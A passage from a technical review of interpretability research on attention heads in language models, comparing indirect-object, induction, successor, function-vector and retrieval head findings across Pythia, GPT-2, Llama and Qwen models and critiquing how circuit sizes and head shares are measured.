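The approximation can be poor. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that tests edges one at a time and prunes those that make little difference. On a copying task in Pythia models above 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2 to 15%. Tigges and colleagues fixed the performance and let circuit size vary, so their circuits keep most of the model's performance but may contain more components than the task needs.

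### The IOI algorithm beyond GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues also used path patching to trace the IOI circuit, which had the same three steps as in GPT-2 small: some heads detect the repeated name, S-Inhibition heads pass the signal on, and Name Movers copy the other name. They then measured how much of each step came from heads of the expected type. For example, they measured the second step by dividing the S-Inhibition heads' effect on the Name Movers by that of all earlier heads.

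These shares were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the logits. They also stayed fairly stable through training once the circuit formed. This supports a claim about the types of head, not their number, because a circuit with three Name Movers and one with thirty could both have a high share.

The circuits differed slightly between model sizes. The one in Pythia-160m has no Duplicate Token heads, while the others do. A more instructive difference is in the heads that lower the logit of whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 small, these heads, called Negative Name Movers, attend to "Mary" and so work against the right answer, whereas comparable heads in the Pythia models lower the logit of the wrong name and so help.

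Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same change in GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small. All the components of the original circuit reappeared, and the model preferred the right name on every prompt. But its one active negative head, L19 H1, attended to the second "John" and lowered the logit of that name. This head contributed more to the logit difference than any other. The OV circuit does the same thing in both models, but the QK circuit makes the head attend to a different name. Someone applying the label from GPT-2 small would correctly expect the head to lower a name's logit, but would wrongly expect this to reduce the logit difference.

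Merullo and colleagues also traced a second task in GPT-2 medium, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one. Of the 32 heads in the top 2% for either task, 25 were in the top 2% for both. IOI also used three S-Inhibition heads and L19 H1, while the colour task instead used three content gatherers similar to those in Chinchilla. The model gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers made four heads behave as they do in IOI. The shared Name Movers therefore responded to the same kind of signal in both tasks.

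### Heads that change jobs during training

The algorithm changes less during training than the heads that implement it. In Pythia-160m, L4 H6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. L5 H9 was the main successor head, which makes the next item in a sequence more likely, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Late in training, it lost this behaviour and L11 H0 gained it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout. Tigges and colleagues suspect that self-repair helps keep it stable, but they did not test this.

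To measure how stable the circuits were, the researchers compared the circuit at each checkpoint with an earlier one, dividing the number of components found in both by the number found in either. This overlap was higher on average in the larger models and dropped suddenly less often, although the pronoun circuits changed substantially even late in training.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject-verb agreement more closely, in Pythia-1b and ten training runs of Pythia-410m. The models learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. At that point, two heads in the last layer of Pythia-1b, L15 H7 and L15 H2, carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, L13 H7 carried more of it than either, and it remained the top head until the end of training.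 None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

The final arrangement in Pythia-1b is among the clearest cases of head-level localization in a model of this size. Yao and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb form. Mean ablation of L13 H7 alone removed 67% of this preference. Switching the subject between singular and plural changes the preference, and replacing only this head's output with its output for the switched subject produced 68% of that change. Adding 18 MLP neurons raised the two figures to 78% and 83%. On Wikipedia sentences, the figures for the same circuit were 73% and 82%, so it does not depend on the templates used to find it.

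Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand, and they do not present the circuit as complete because L15 H2 still carries part of the signal. Pythia-1b has about eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but fewer attention heads (128), so studying it does not show what happens when a model has many more heads.

Attention heads can keep their jobs through continued training. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) examined a 124-million-parameter model whose developers switched it to a different collection of web text partway through training. The same five induction heads passed a fixed threshold before and after the switch. Prakash and colleagues found that most of the heads in Llama-7B's box-tracking circuit stayed in the same group after fine-tuning. Most of the switching between heads in Pythia-1b happened early in training, so a list of heads from a finished model may stay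 valid longer than the Pythia checkpoints suggest, though it would still need checking after each round of training.

### Circuits that depend on the input sample

Two circuits can also differ because researchers used different prompts to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The team drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training text, plus a mixture, and took three samples of each. They found a circuit for each sample in each of five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

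The circuits for rare words were larger, and circuits for different frequency bands contained different edges. However, the edges found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. A core of edges that appeared in most bands reached at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Even samples from the same band gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many interchangeable sets of edges, and they call the false appearance of separate mechanisms "phantom specialization". A smaller test on subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern.

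Their method can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In the six models where direct ablation had shown separate components for copying and recall, the same tests found two mechanisms. The main experiment did not look for specialization at particular token positions or inside a component.

If a head belongs to the circuit for one task, model or checkpoint but not another, the difference may therefore come from the search used to find the circuits. This could explain some of the turnover that Tigges and colleagues saw between checkpoints, because they used only 70 examples to find each IOI circuit. The change in L4 H6 is better supported, because they scored that head's behaviour directly.

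Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a list of components can look more complete than it is. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the edges the search had chosen. Most studies of attention heads keep all these connections, so they test much more of the model than a reader would expect from the list of heads.

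### Counting heads and measuring their share

Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in a circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both indirect object identification (IOI) and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. They interpret this to mean that more heads share the same role in larger models, and that individual heads do not become more specialized.

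The numbers support this only weakly. They come from just six model sizes, so a correlation of 0.6 or 0.72 could easily arise by chance. The averages include early checkpoints, when the models could not yet do the tasks and the circuits meant little. They also count MLP blocks together with heads. And the extra heads in a larger circuit could just as well do new jobs as old ones.

A rising count can also go with a falling share of the model. The circuits from earlier sections illustrate this.

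| Circuit | Heads in the circuit | Heads in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 26 | 144 | 18.1% |
| Llama-7B, seven boxes | 72 | 1,024 | 7.0% |
| Chinchilla 70B, answer letters | 32 | 5,120 | 0.6% |

Read as a trend, the last column would say that larger models use a far smaller part of themselves for each task, which would be good news for an auditor. The second column would say that the number of heads first rises and then falls. Neither reading is safe, because the three studies stopped adding heads for different reasons:

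- In GPT-2 small, the researchers worked back to the start of the computation and also included eight backup heads.
- In Llama-7B, they chose 90 candidates in advance and dropped those that added less than 1%.
- In Chinchilla, they took the components that made up 80% of the positive direct effect on the answer's letter. This left out heads that act through other heads, such as the main content gatherer.

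The effect of such a rule is visible within one architecture. In Goat, a fine-tuned Llama-7B, a search that started from 200 candidate heads found a circuit of 175. That is 17.1% of the model's heads, almost the same share as in GPT-2 small.

Applying the same rule to every model can also largely predetermine the result. Xu reports that 17 to 19% of heads have identifiable specialized roles in three models of 124 to 410 million parameters. Xu ranked the heads by how much their output varied with the content of the prompt, then tried to classify only the top 30 of 144 or the top 80 of 384. Both cut-offs are 20.8% of the heads, so the share could not have been higher than that, and most of the top heads did fit a class. A second method gave 18.1% and 18.5% in two of these models, but between 4.7% and 27.3% in three models with about a billion active parameters.

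Xu's counts of induction heads are more useful because they have no such ceiling. A head qualified if its attention to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence was at least 50 times what uniform attention would give. That threshold selected 11 of 384 heads in Pythia-410m (2.9%), 3 of 128 in Pythia-1b (2.3%) and 3 of 256 in OLMo 1B (1.2%). Removing the selected heads eliminated at least 94% of each model's accuracy on repeated random tokens, though that accuracy was only 1 to 4% to begin with. Eliminating the rest in Pythia-1b required lowering the threshold to 10 times uniform attention, which selects 11 heads instead of 3.

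Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for copying circuits in each model with the same method, so the circuits can be compared across models. The table gives one circuit per model, and its last column is derived from the two before it.

| Model | Attention heads | Possible edges | Share in circuit | Edges in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 48 | 1,324 | 32.9% | about 440 |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 11,467 | 12.2% | about 1,400 |
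| Pythia-410m | 384 | 80,581 | 4.3% | about 3,500 |
| Pythia-1b | 128 | 10,009 | 9.4% | about 940 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 384 | 80,581 | 2.6% | about 2,100 |

The share is generally lower in models with more possible edges, and the count is generally higher. Neither follows the number of parameters closely, because Pythia-1b has fewer and wider heads than the next smaller and next larger models. The stopping rule also varied a little, because the researchers chose a pruning threshold for each model, and the circuits from the two largest models reproduced the full model's output less exactly than the others did.

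### Ambiguous words at 14 and 410 million parameters

The number of heads in a larger model does not show what the additional heads do. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) compared Pythia-14m, which has 24 heads, with Pythia-410m, which has 384. They studied ambiguous nouns such as "lamb", which means different things in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". To measure how well each model separates the meanings, they tested how much of the variation in human ratings of relatedness its vectors for the noun could explain. The small model's vectors explained 15% of the variation, and the larger model's explained 52%.

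In both models, the researchers found heads that attend from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. When they inserted "kind of" between the two words, L3 H1, one of the two main heads in Pythia-14m, still attended to the right word, but the other, L3 H2, mostly attended to whatever came just before the noun. When a verb settled the meaning, as in "He swung the bat", neither head attended to the verb. Several heads in Pythia-410m, including L1 H14, kept attending to the informative word through all these changes. On this task, a general description fits heads in the larger model better.

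The main heads also mattered less individually in Pythia-410m. In both models, disabling their query and key weights reduced performance more than disabling other heads in the same layers, but the reduction was about 30 times smaller in Pythia-410m. In that model's final layers, disabling the main heads reduced performance no more than disabling other heads.

This is partly arithmetic, since one head is about 4% of the smaller model's heads and 0.3% of the larger model's. Rivière and Trott also suggest that several heads in Pythia-410m have overlapping functions, which would explain how a head can have a clear job and yet be nearly dispensable. However, they report effects only for individual heads in that model, so their results do not show what the model would lose without the whole group.

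### Models of similar size from different families

The Pythia models are similar in design and training, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other families. A companion study, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, continuing a sequence, and linking variables to values. For each task and model, Xu selected groups of heads by their attention patterns, ablated each group, and compared the damage with that from ablating matched random heads.

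The procedure worked in all three model families but identified different heads. No two of the twelve task-model combinations had both the same most damaging group of heads and a comparable effect. In OLMoE, heads that attend to the previous token mattered most on all four tasks except IOI.

Xu's result fits poorly with the recurring IOI circuit in Pythia, but Tigges and colleagues tested whether each step of a known algorithm was present, while Xu tested which group of heads a model could least do without. Two models could run the same algorithm and differ in which step has backups. Xu's result does mean that researchers can't find the critical group in one model and assume that heads with the same attention pattern are critical in another.

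Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied six models that correctly answered at least 98% of questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" They swapped the two numbers to reverse the correct answer, then restored one head's original output at a time. An effect of 1 means that restoring the head's output fully recovered the original answer's lead.

| Model | Top head | Effect | Effect of the second head | Effect of the third head |
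|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | L17 H1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | L24 H5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 4B | L22 H5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | L18 H15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | L15 H4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | L25 H8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that one or two heads carry out the comparison in the Qwen models, while many heads share it in Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Their figures support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose top head stands out from the rest more than Qwen2.5 7B's does.

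The researchers' second reason for separating the families comes from projecting the residual stream onto the two directions in which it varied most. In the Qwen models, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" separated only after the layer with the key heads. In Llama they separated from layer 13, two layers before the top head, and in Gemma from about layer 18, seven layers before its top head. The top heads in Llama and Gemma may therefore pass on a result that earlier layers have already computed. But the answer could also be present earlier in the Qwen models, in a direction that varies too little to show up in this projection. The safer conclusion is that Llama 3 8B has a prominent head for this task, which may contribute something different from the Qwen heads.

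### Grouped-query attention

Differences between families could also come from the design of the attention layers. In the original design, multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, because this reduces the memory needed to process long texts. With $h$ query heads and $n$ sets of keys and values in a layer, query head $i$ computes

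$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}, \qquad r = h/n$$

where $d$ is the width of a head and the brackets round down. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads in each layer, so $r$ is 6. Query heads 0 to 5 use the first key-value head, and query heads 6 to 11 use the second. Each query head still has its own queries and its own output matrix. It can attend to different positions from its neighbours and write something different into the residual stream.

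In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that attention design, more than size, determines how concentrated a circuit is. The study compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, on IOI, induction on random tokens, and factual recall. For each task, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, most important first, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The recall test has two versions, one with the facts each model knows and one with only the facts all three models in the family know. The table gives the number of heads removed.

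| Model | IOI | Induction | Recall, own facts | Recall, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M had no measurable ability on the induction task, so its entry is not evidence about a circuit. Apart from that entry, the contrast is large for induction and most of the recall results but small for IOI, where two or three heads were enough in the larger Pythia models. The Pythia recall results also depend heavily on which facts were tested. Pythia-6.9B needed 4 removals for the facts it knew and 93 for the easier shared ones.

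Venkatesh also reports that recall in Qwen2.5 changes abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and comes to depend on a single bottleneck in layer 0, the first layer. The next table gives the evidence for the Qwen models. Its IOI columns show the logit difference before and after removing the top head.

| Model | Query heads and key-value heads per layer | Layer of top IOI head | IOI before | IOI after | Top recall head | Recall accuracy without layer 0 attention |
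|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 and 2 | 23 | 0.39 | −0.15 | L4 H7 | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 and 2 | 0 | 1.37 | −1.03 | L0 H6 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 and 4 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.08 | L0 H0 | 4.8% |

The study gives inconsistent figures for its smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The results table and one passage give one as the number of removals needed to break recall, but the next passage gives eight. If one is right, all three models break after a single removal, and the only abrupt change is in which layer contains the top head. If eight is right, the models do differ in how concentrated the circuit is. The study also describes the figures in the last column in two ways, as the result of removing all the attention heads in layer 0 and as the result of removing one key-value head.

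#### The size of what is removed

Each removal disables one head in Pythia. In Qwen2.5, it removes a key-value head, which disables all six or seven query heads that depend on it. These make up half of the query heads in a layer in the two smaller Qwen2.5 models and a quarter in the largest.

Converting the induction results to query heads could reverse the comparison, making Qwen2.5's circuits less concentrated than Pythia's. If the six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B were six different key-value heads, they disabled 36 of the model's 336 query heads, or 10.7%. The 22 removals in Pythia-1.4B are 5.7% of its heads. At about 7 billion parameters, the removals cover up to 42 of 784 query heads in Qwen2.5 (5.4%) and 28 of 1,024 in Pythia (2.7%). For recall, some of the gap remains, since six query heads are still far fewer than the 36 to 50 in Pythia-1.4B.

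Venkatesh regards the bottleneck as a real consequence of sharing, and it matters to anybody who wants to switch a behaviour off. But it does not show that a single query head produces the behaviour. Researchers could test that by removing each query head's output separately, as Sun and colleagues did when they patched single heads in Llama 3 8B, which also uses grouped-query attention.

#### Damage to the first layer

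In the two larger Qwen models, the top heads for both IOI and recall are in layer 0. Every later layer depends on its output, so removing half of its attention, or a quarter in the 7B model, may damage the model's processing of any text. For example, Xu found that removing all 16 heads in layer 0 of a 51-million-parameter model raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96. Removing only the four heads that served a retrieval task raised the loss to 1.82 but harmed the task nearly as much.

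Venkatesh's controls do not settle this. Removing a random head in a middle layer did not harm performance on IOI, and removing heads in other layers did not reduce recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But Venkatesh reports no comparison with another head in layer 0 and no measurement of loss on ordinary text. The reversed preference in IOI does not prove a specific effect either, because a damaged model might favour "John", which occurs twice and is the most recent name.

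Venkatesh also found that the same Qwen heads dominated for easy and hard facts, and suggests that a monitor built on such a circuit would behave consistently. But the same heads would also dominate if disrupting them damaged the model's performance on all text, and monitoring such heads would reveal little about any particular behaviour.

#### Other differences between the families

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure, as Venkatesh acknowledges. In the recall test, Pythia was given sentences to complete, while Qwen2.5 was given questions to answer. Comparing sizes within each family avoids some of these problems, but it cannot separate the effect of attention design from the families' other differences.

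Results from other models don't fit the hypothesis about attention design. No head stood out when Gemma 2 9B, which uses grouped-query attention, compared numbers. In Olmo 7B, which uses multi-head attention, Wiegreffe and colleagues found a single head in layer 24 that switched the model's multiple-choice answer. The tasks and methods differ, so these results don't refute the hypothesis, but they make it unlikely that attention design alone determines how concentrated a circuit is. To isolate its effect, Venkatesh proposes training two models that differ only in whether they use grouped-query attention.

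## Head types found by a score in many models

Researchers who trace a circuit start from one task and work back to the heads responsible for it. Another method takes less work and starts from something a head might do, such as continuing a repeated phrase. Researchers score and rank every head in a model on this behaviour, ablate the top heads and compare the damage with that from ablating random heads. Much of the evidence that types of head recur across model sizes comes from this method, because the same test can run on any model. Researchers have also used it to look for heads specialised in mathematics or code.

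### Two scores and what they measure

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used two scores that measure different things. The first identifies induction heads. They take 50 random tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, and repeat the sequence, writing $r'_i$ for the second occurrence of $r_i$. At $r'_i$, an induction head should attend to $r_{i+1}$, the token that followed the first occurrence. The score for head $a$ adds up its attention weights on those tokens:

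$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They average this over 1,000 random sequences and divide by the head's total attention, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

The second score identifies function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Suppose a prompt lists ten pairs of opposites, such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", and ends with "early:". Yin and Steinhardt average the head's output over many such prompts, which gives $\bar{a}^t$ for task $t$. They then shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything, and run the model on this corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$. Finally they insert the average output and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

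$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$.

The induction score depends only on where a head attends, while the function-vector score measures the effect of what it writes.

Either score can rank the heads of any model, so taking the top 2% of heads in Llama-2-7B always gives 20 heads, whether or not any of them does the job in question. Yin and Steinhardt found very low function-vector scores in Llama-2-7B and Pythia-70m, but taking the top 2% still yields "function-vector heads" in both models. Evidence that a model has a given type of head therefore has to come from thresholds and controls. With a fixed threshold, a model can have no heads of that type. A comparison with random heads, ideally from the same layers, shows whether the selected heads matter more than others.

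### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They identified induction heads using repeated random tokens, and required a head both to attend to the right token and to make it more likely. Because the tokens are random, the model can't continue the sequence from knowledge of ordinary text.

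In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window early in training, from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models gained most of their ability to use earlier text, which Olsson and colleagues measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. When they changed the architecture in a way that shifted one of these events, the other shifted too.

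Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning in models of any size. In large models, this would require a fuzzier match, in which the current token only has to resemble an earlier one. Anthropic later studied this kind of induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal only for small models without MLP blocks, and as medium and correlational for large models.

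### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, searched for successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Their score needs no prompts, because they compute it from the weights. For a token $t$, they calculate

$$W_U W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

where $W_E$ turns the token into a vector, $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP block and $W_{OV}$ is the head's combined value and output matrix. The result is the head's effect on the logits if it attends only to $t$. A head passes on "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day. Gould and colleagues tested eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, letters and months, and required a head to pass on more than half of the tokens.

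Some models have no head that meets this threshold. GPT-2 Large has no successor head, although the next larger model, GPT-2 XL, does. In Pythia-1.4b, head L12 H0 scores eight times as high as the next-highest head.

The successor heads also seem to use similar input in different models. Gould and colleagues decomposed the output of the first MLP block with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few recurring directions. One direction was present for "2", "32", "second" and "February", and nine others corresponded to the other final digits. When they removed the direction for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the one for 7, L12 H0 favoured "eighth". Such edits did not work for days or letters. The head also generally favours larger numbers, which the ten directions do not explain.

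On ordinary text, L12 H0 does more than count. Gould and colleagues removed its direct contribution to the logits on 128 passages and examined where this made the model's predictions worse. Succession accounted for 38% of the total increase in loss. Acronyms, copying and choosing a larger number made up much of the rest, and 29% fit none of these categories. The label describes the head's main job, but the head also affects predictions when there is nothing to count.

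They also collected 64 numbered lists from real text. On every list, removing L12 H0 reduced the logit of the right next item more than removing any other head did. All of these tests on text used Pythia-1.4b. For models of 7 and 12 billion parameters, the score shows that some head's weights can turn an item into its successor, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on that head.

### Function-vector heads up to 70 billion parameters

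Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced the function-vector score and tested it in models of 6 to 70 billion parameters. The top heads in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the prompt's examples. Todd and colleagues added the average outputs of the top heads together to form one vector for each task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t$$

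where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. They then added this function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The prompts had either shuffled examples or none at all. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, such as producing opposites, plurals or French translations, before and after adding the vector.

| Model | Heads used | Shuffled examples | No examples |
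|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 10 of 448 | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 50 of 2,816 | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. The vectors also worked in other kinds of text. When GPT-J had to continue a sentence about what a word means, adding the vector for opposites raised the share of continuations containing the opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers later computation and does not simply contain the answer.

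This is strong evidence that the output of a small group of heads can specify a task in a 70-billion-parameter model. It does not show how concentrated the job is, because the share of about 2% in every row results from Todd and colleagues choosing the number of heads roughly in proportion to the model's total. The experiments also do not show whether a model needs these heads when the prompt contains good examples.

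### Which heads few-shot learning needs

Yin and Steinhardt tested that need directly by comparing induction heads and function-vector heads, two competing explanations for few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They used 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B.

In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no head in common. In the other five, 5 to 15% of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads. The two scores are still related, since in most models the top function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Ablating the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that contribute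 a fair amount to function vectors.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each type while sparing the top 2% of the other. For example, to remove 50 induction heads from Pythia-6.9b, they would take the 50 highest-ranked induction heads that were not among the top 20 function-vector heads. They replaced the outputs of between 1% and 20% of each model's heads with those heads' average outputs. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads, with ten examples in each prompt.

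Without the exclusion, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads but less than removing function-vector heads. With the exclusion, removing induction heads from models above one billion parameters reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two types widened as model size increased. In Pythia-70m, removing either type had similar effects.

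Induction scores changed little with model size, so a survey that used only the score would correctly find that induction heads persist from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It would not show that they become less important for few-shot accuracy in larger models. What else a model has learned partly determines how much a capability depends on a type of head. An ablation in a small model can therefore identify a type of head that larger models also have, but it may not predict what those models would lose without it.

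In the Pythia checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which then declined, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help a model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads are polysemantic and still perform induction alongside other jobs, but find this harder to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

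When the experimenters remove induction heads, they keep any that rank highly on both the induction and function-vector scores. The experiment therefore cannot show whether those heads help with few-shot tasks partly through induction. Its result applies only to induction heads that are not also strong function-vector heads.

#### Two meanings of in-context learning

The findings conflict less with those of Olsson and colleagues than they seem to, because the two teams measured different abilities. When Yin and Steinhardt used the earlier team's measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, their result reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew.

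Induction heads can also be essential when a model must continue a pattern in its prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models had to learn the regularities of artificial token sequences. Zero-ablating all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect. Induction heads therefore become less important above one billion parameters for learning tasks from examples, but not for everything that a model learns from its prompt.

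### Heads for abstract rules in Llama 3 70B

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* applies the design to a more abstract skill in Llama 3 70B, which has 5,120 heads. Each prompt gives two examples of a pattern and asks the model to complete a third. The pattern is either ABA, in which the last word repeats the first, or ABB, in which it repeats the second. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

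The researchers' score separates the pattern from the words. These two prompts use invented words:

- Prompt 1 (ABA): "cat moon cat", "tree pen tree", "door fish"
- Prompt 2 (ABB): "moon cat cat", "pen tree tree", "fish door"

The answer to both is "door". Suppose the researchers copy a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the head carries the word, the answer should remain "door". If it carries the instruction to repeat the second item, the answer should change to "fish", which is second in the first prompt. The score is the change in the lead of "fish" over "door":

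$$s = \big(f^*[\text{fish}] - f^*[\text{door}]\big) - \big(f[\text{fish}] - f[\text{door}]\big)$$

where $f$ gives the logits on the first prompt and $f^*$ gives them after patching.

The researchers used this score to find two types of head. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third word of each example. They attend to the earlier word that the third word repeats, and they output mainly that earlier word's place in the pattern. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt and predict which place the next word should come from. The researchers then used a second pair of prompts, which share a pattern but swap the last two words, to identify a third type in late layers. They call these retrieval heads because they retrieve the actual word.

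The researchers then ablated the heads of each type cumulatively, starting with the highest scores, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they instead ablated the lowest-scoring head in the same layer as each of these heads, and they had to ablate almost every head in the model before the effect was similar. Matching the layers makes this control stricter, but choosing the lowest-scoring heads makes it more lenient because those heads are the least likely to matter.

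Symbolic induction heads are mostly not ordinary induction heads, since the two scores had a correlation of only 0.13. The symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with the function-vector score, and the researchers conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. They calculated both scores on the same ABA and ABB problems, which may make the agreement look closer than it would be on other tasks. Even so, a new score can find a known group of heads again, so a longer list of head types does not necessarily mean that a model has more kinds of specialised head.

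### Retrieval heads

"Retrieval head" more often refers to a head that copies words from a long text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* introduced this meaning together with a score based on needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model has to find one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text. A head gets credit for a token if it attends most strongly to that token in the needle just as the model produces the same token. With $k$ for the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ for those that head $h$ copies, the score is

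$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies four of the needle's ten tokens scores 0.4. The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and counted it as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

The tests covered Llama 2, Yi, Qwen1.5 and Mistral models, mostly between 6 and 34 billion parameters. In each model, about 3 to 6% of heads passed the threshold, and 45 to 73% scored zero. The share of heads that passed could have varied between models, unlike the 2% in the function-vector studies, so its stability is a finding about models of different sizes.

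The same heads scored high after fine-tuning or training on longer texts, with a correlation above 0.8 between a base model and its variants. Between families the correlation was below 0.1, which the researchers attribute to different training. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there was little reason to expect head 5 in one family to match head 5 in another. The low correlation therefore does not show that the families retrieve text differently.

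Masking the top 50 retrieval heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while masking 50 random heads had a much weaker effect. The models failed gradually as more retrieval heads were masked. In one test, the needle was a sentence recommending eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some of the heads masked, the model could mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With all of them masked, it suggested the Golden Gate Bridge instead. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained on longer texts, 12 heads were active in every test, while others responded only to certain words or contexts. This supports the view that a group of heads shares the job, with the strongest heads being general and the others covering parts of the text.

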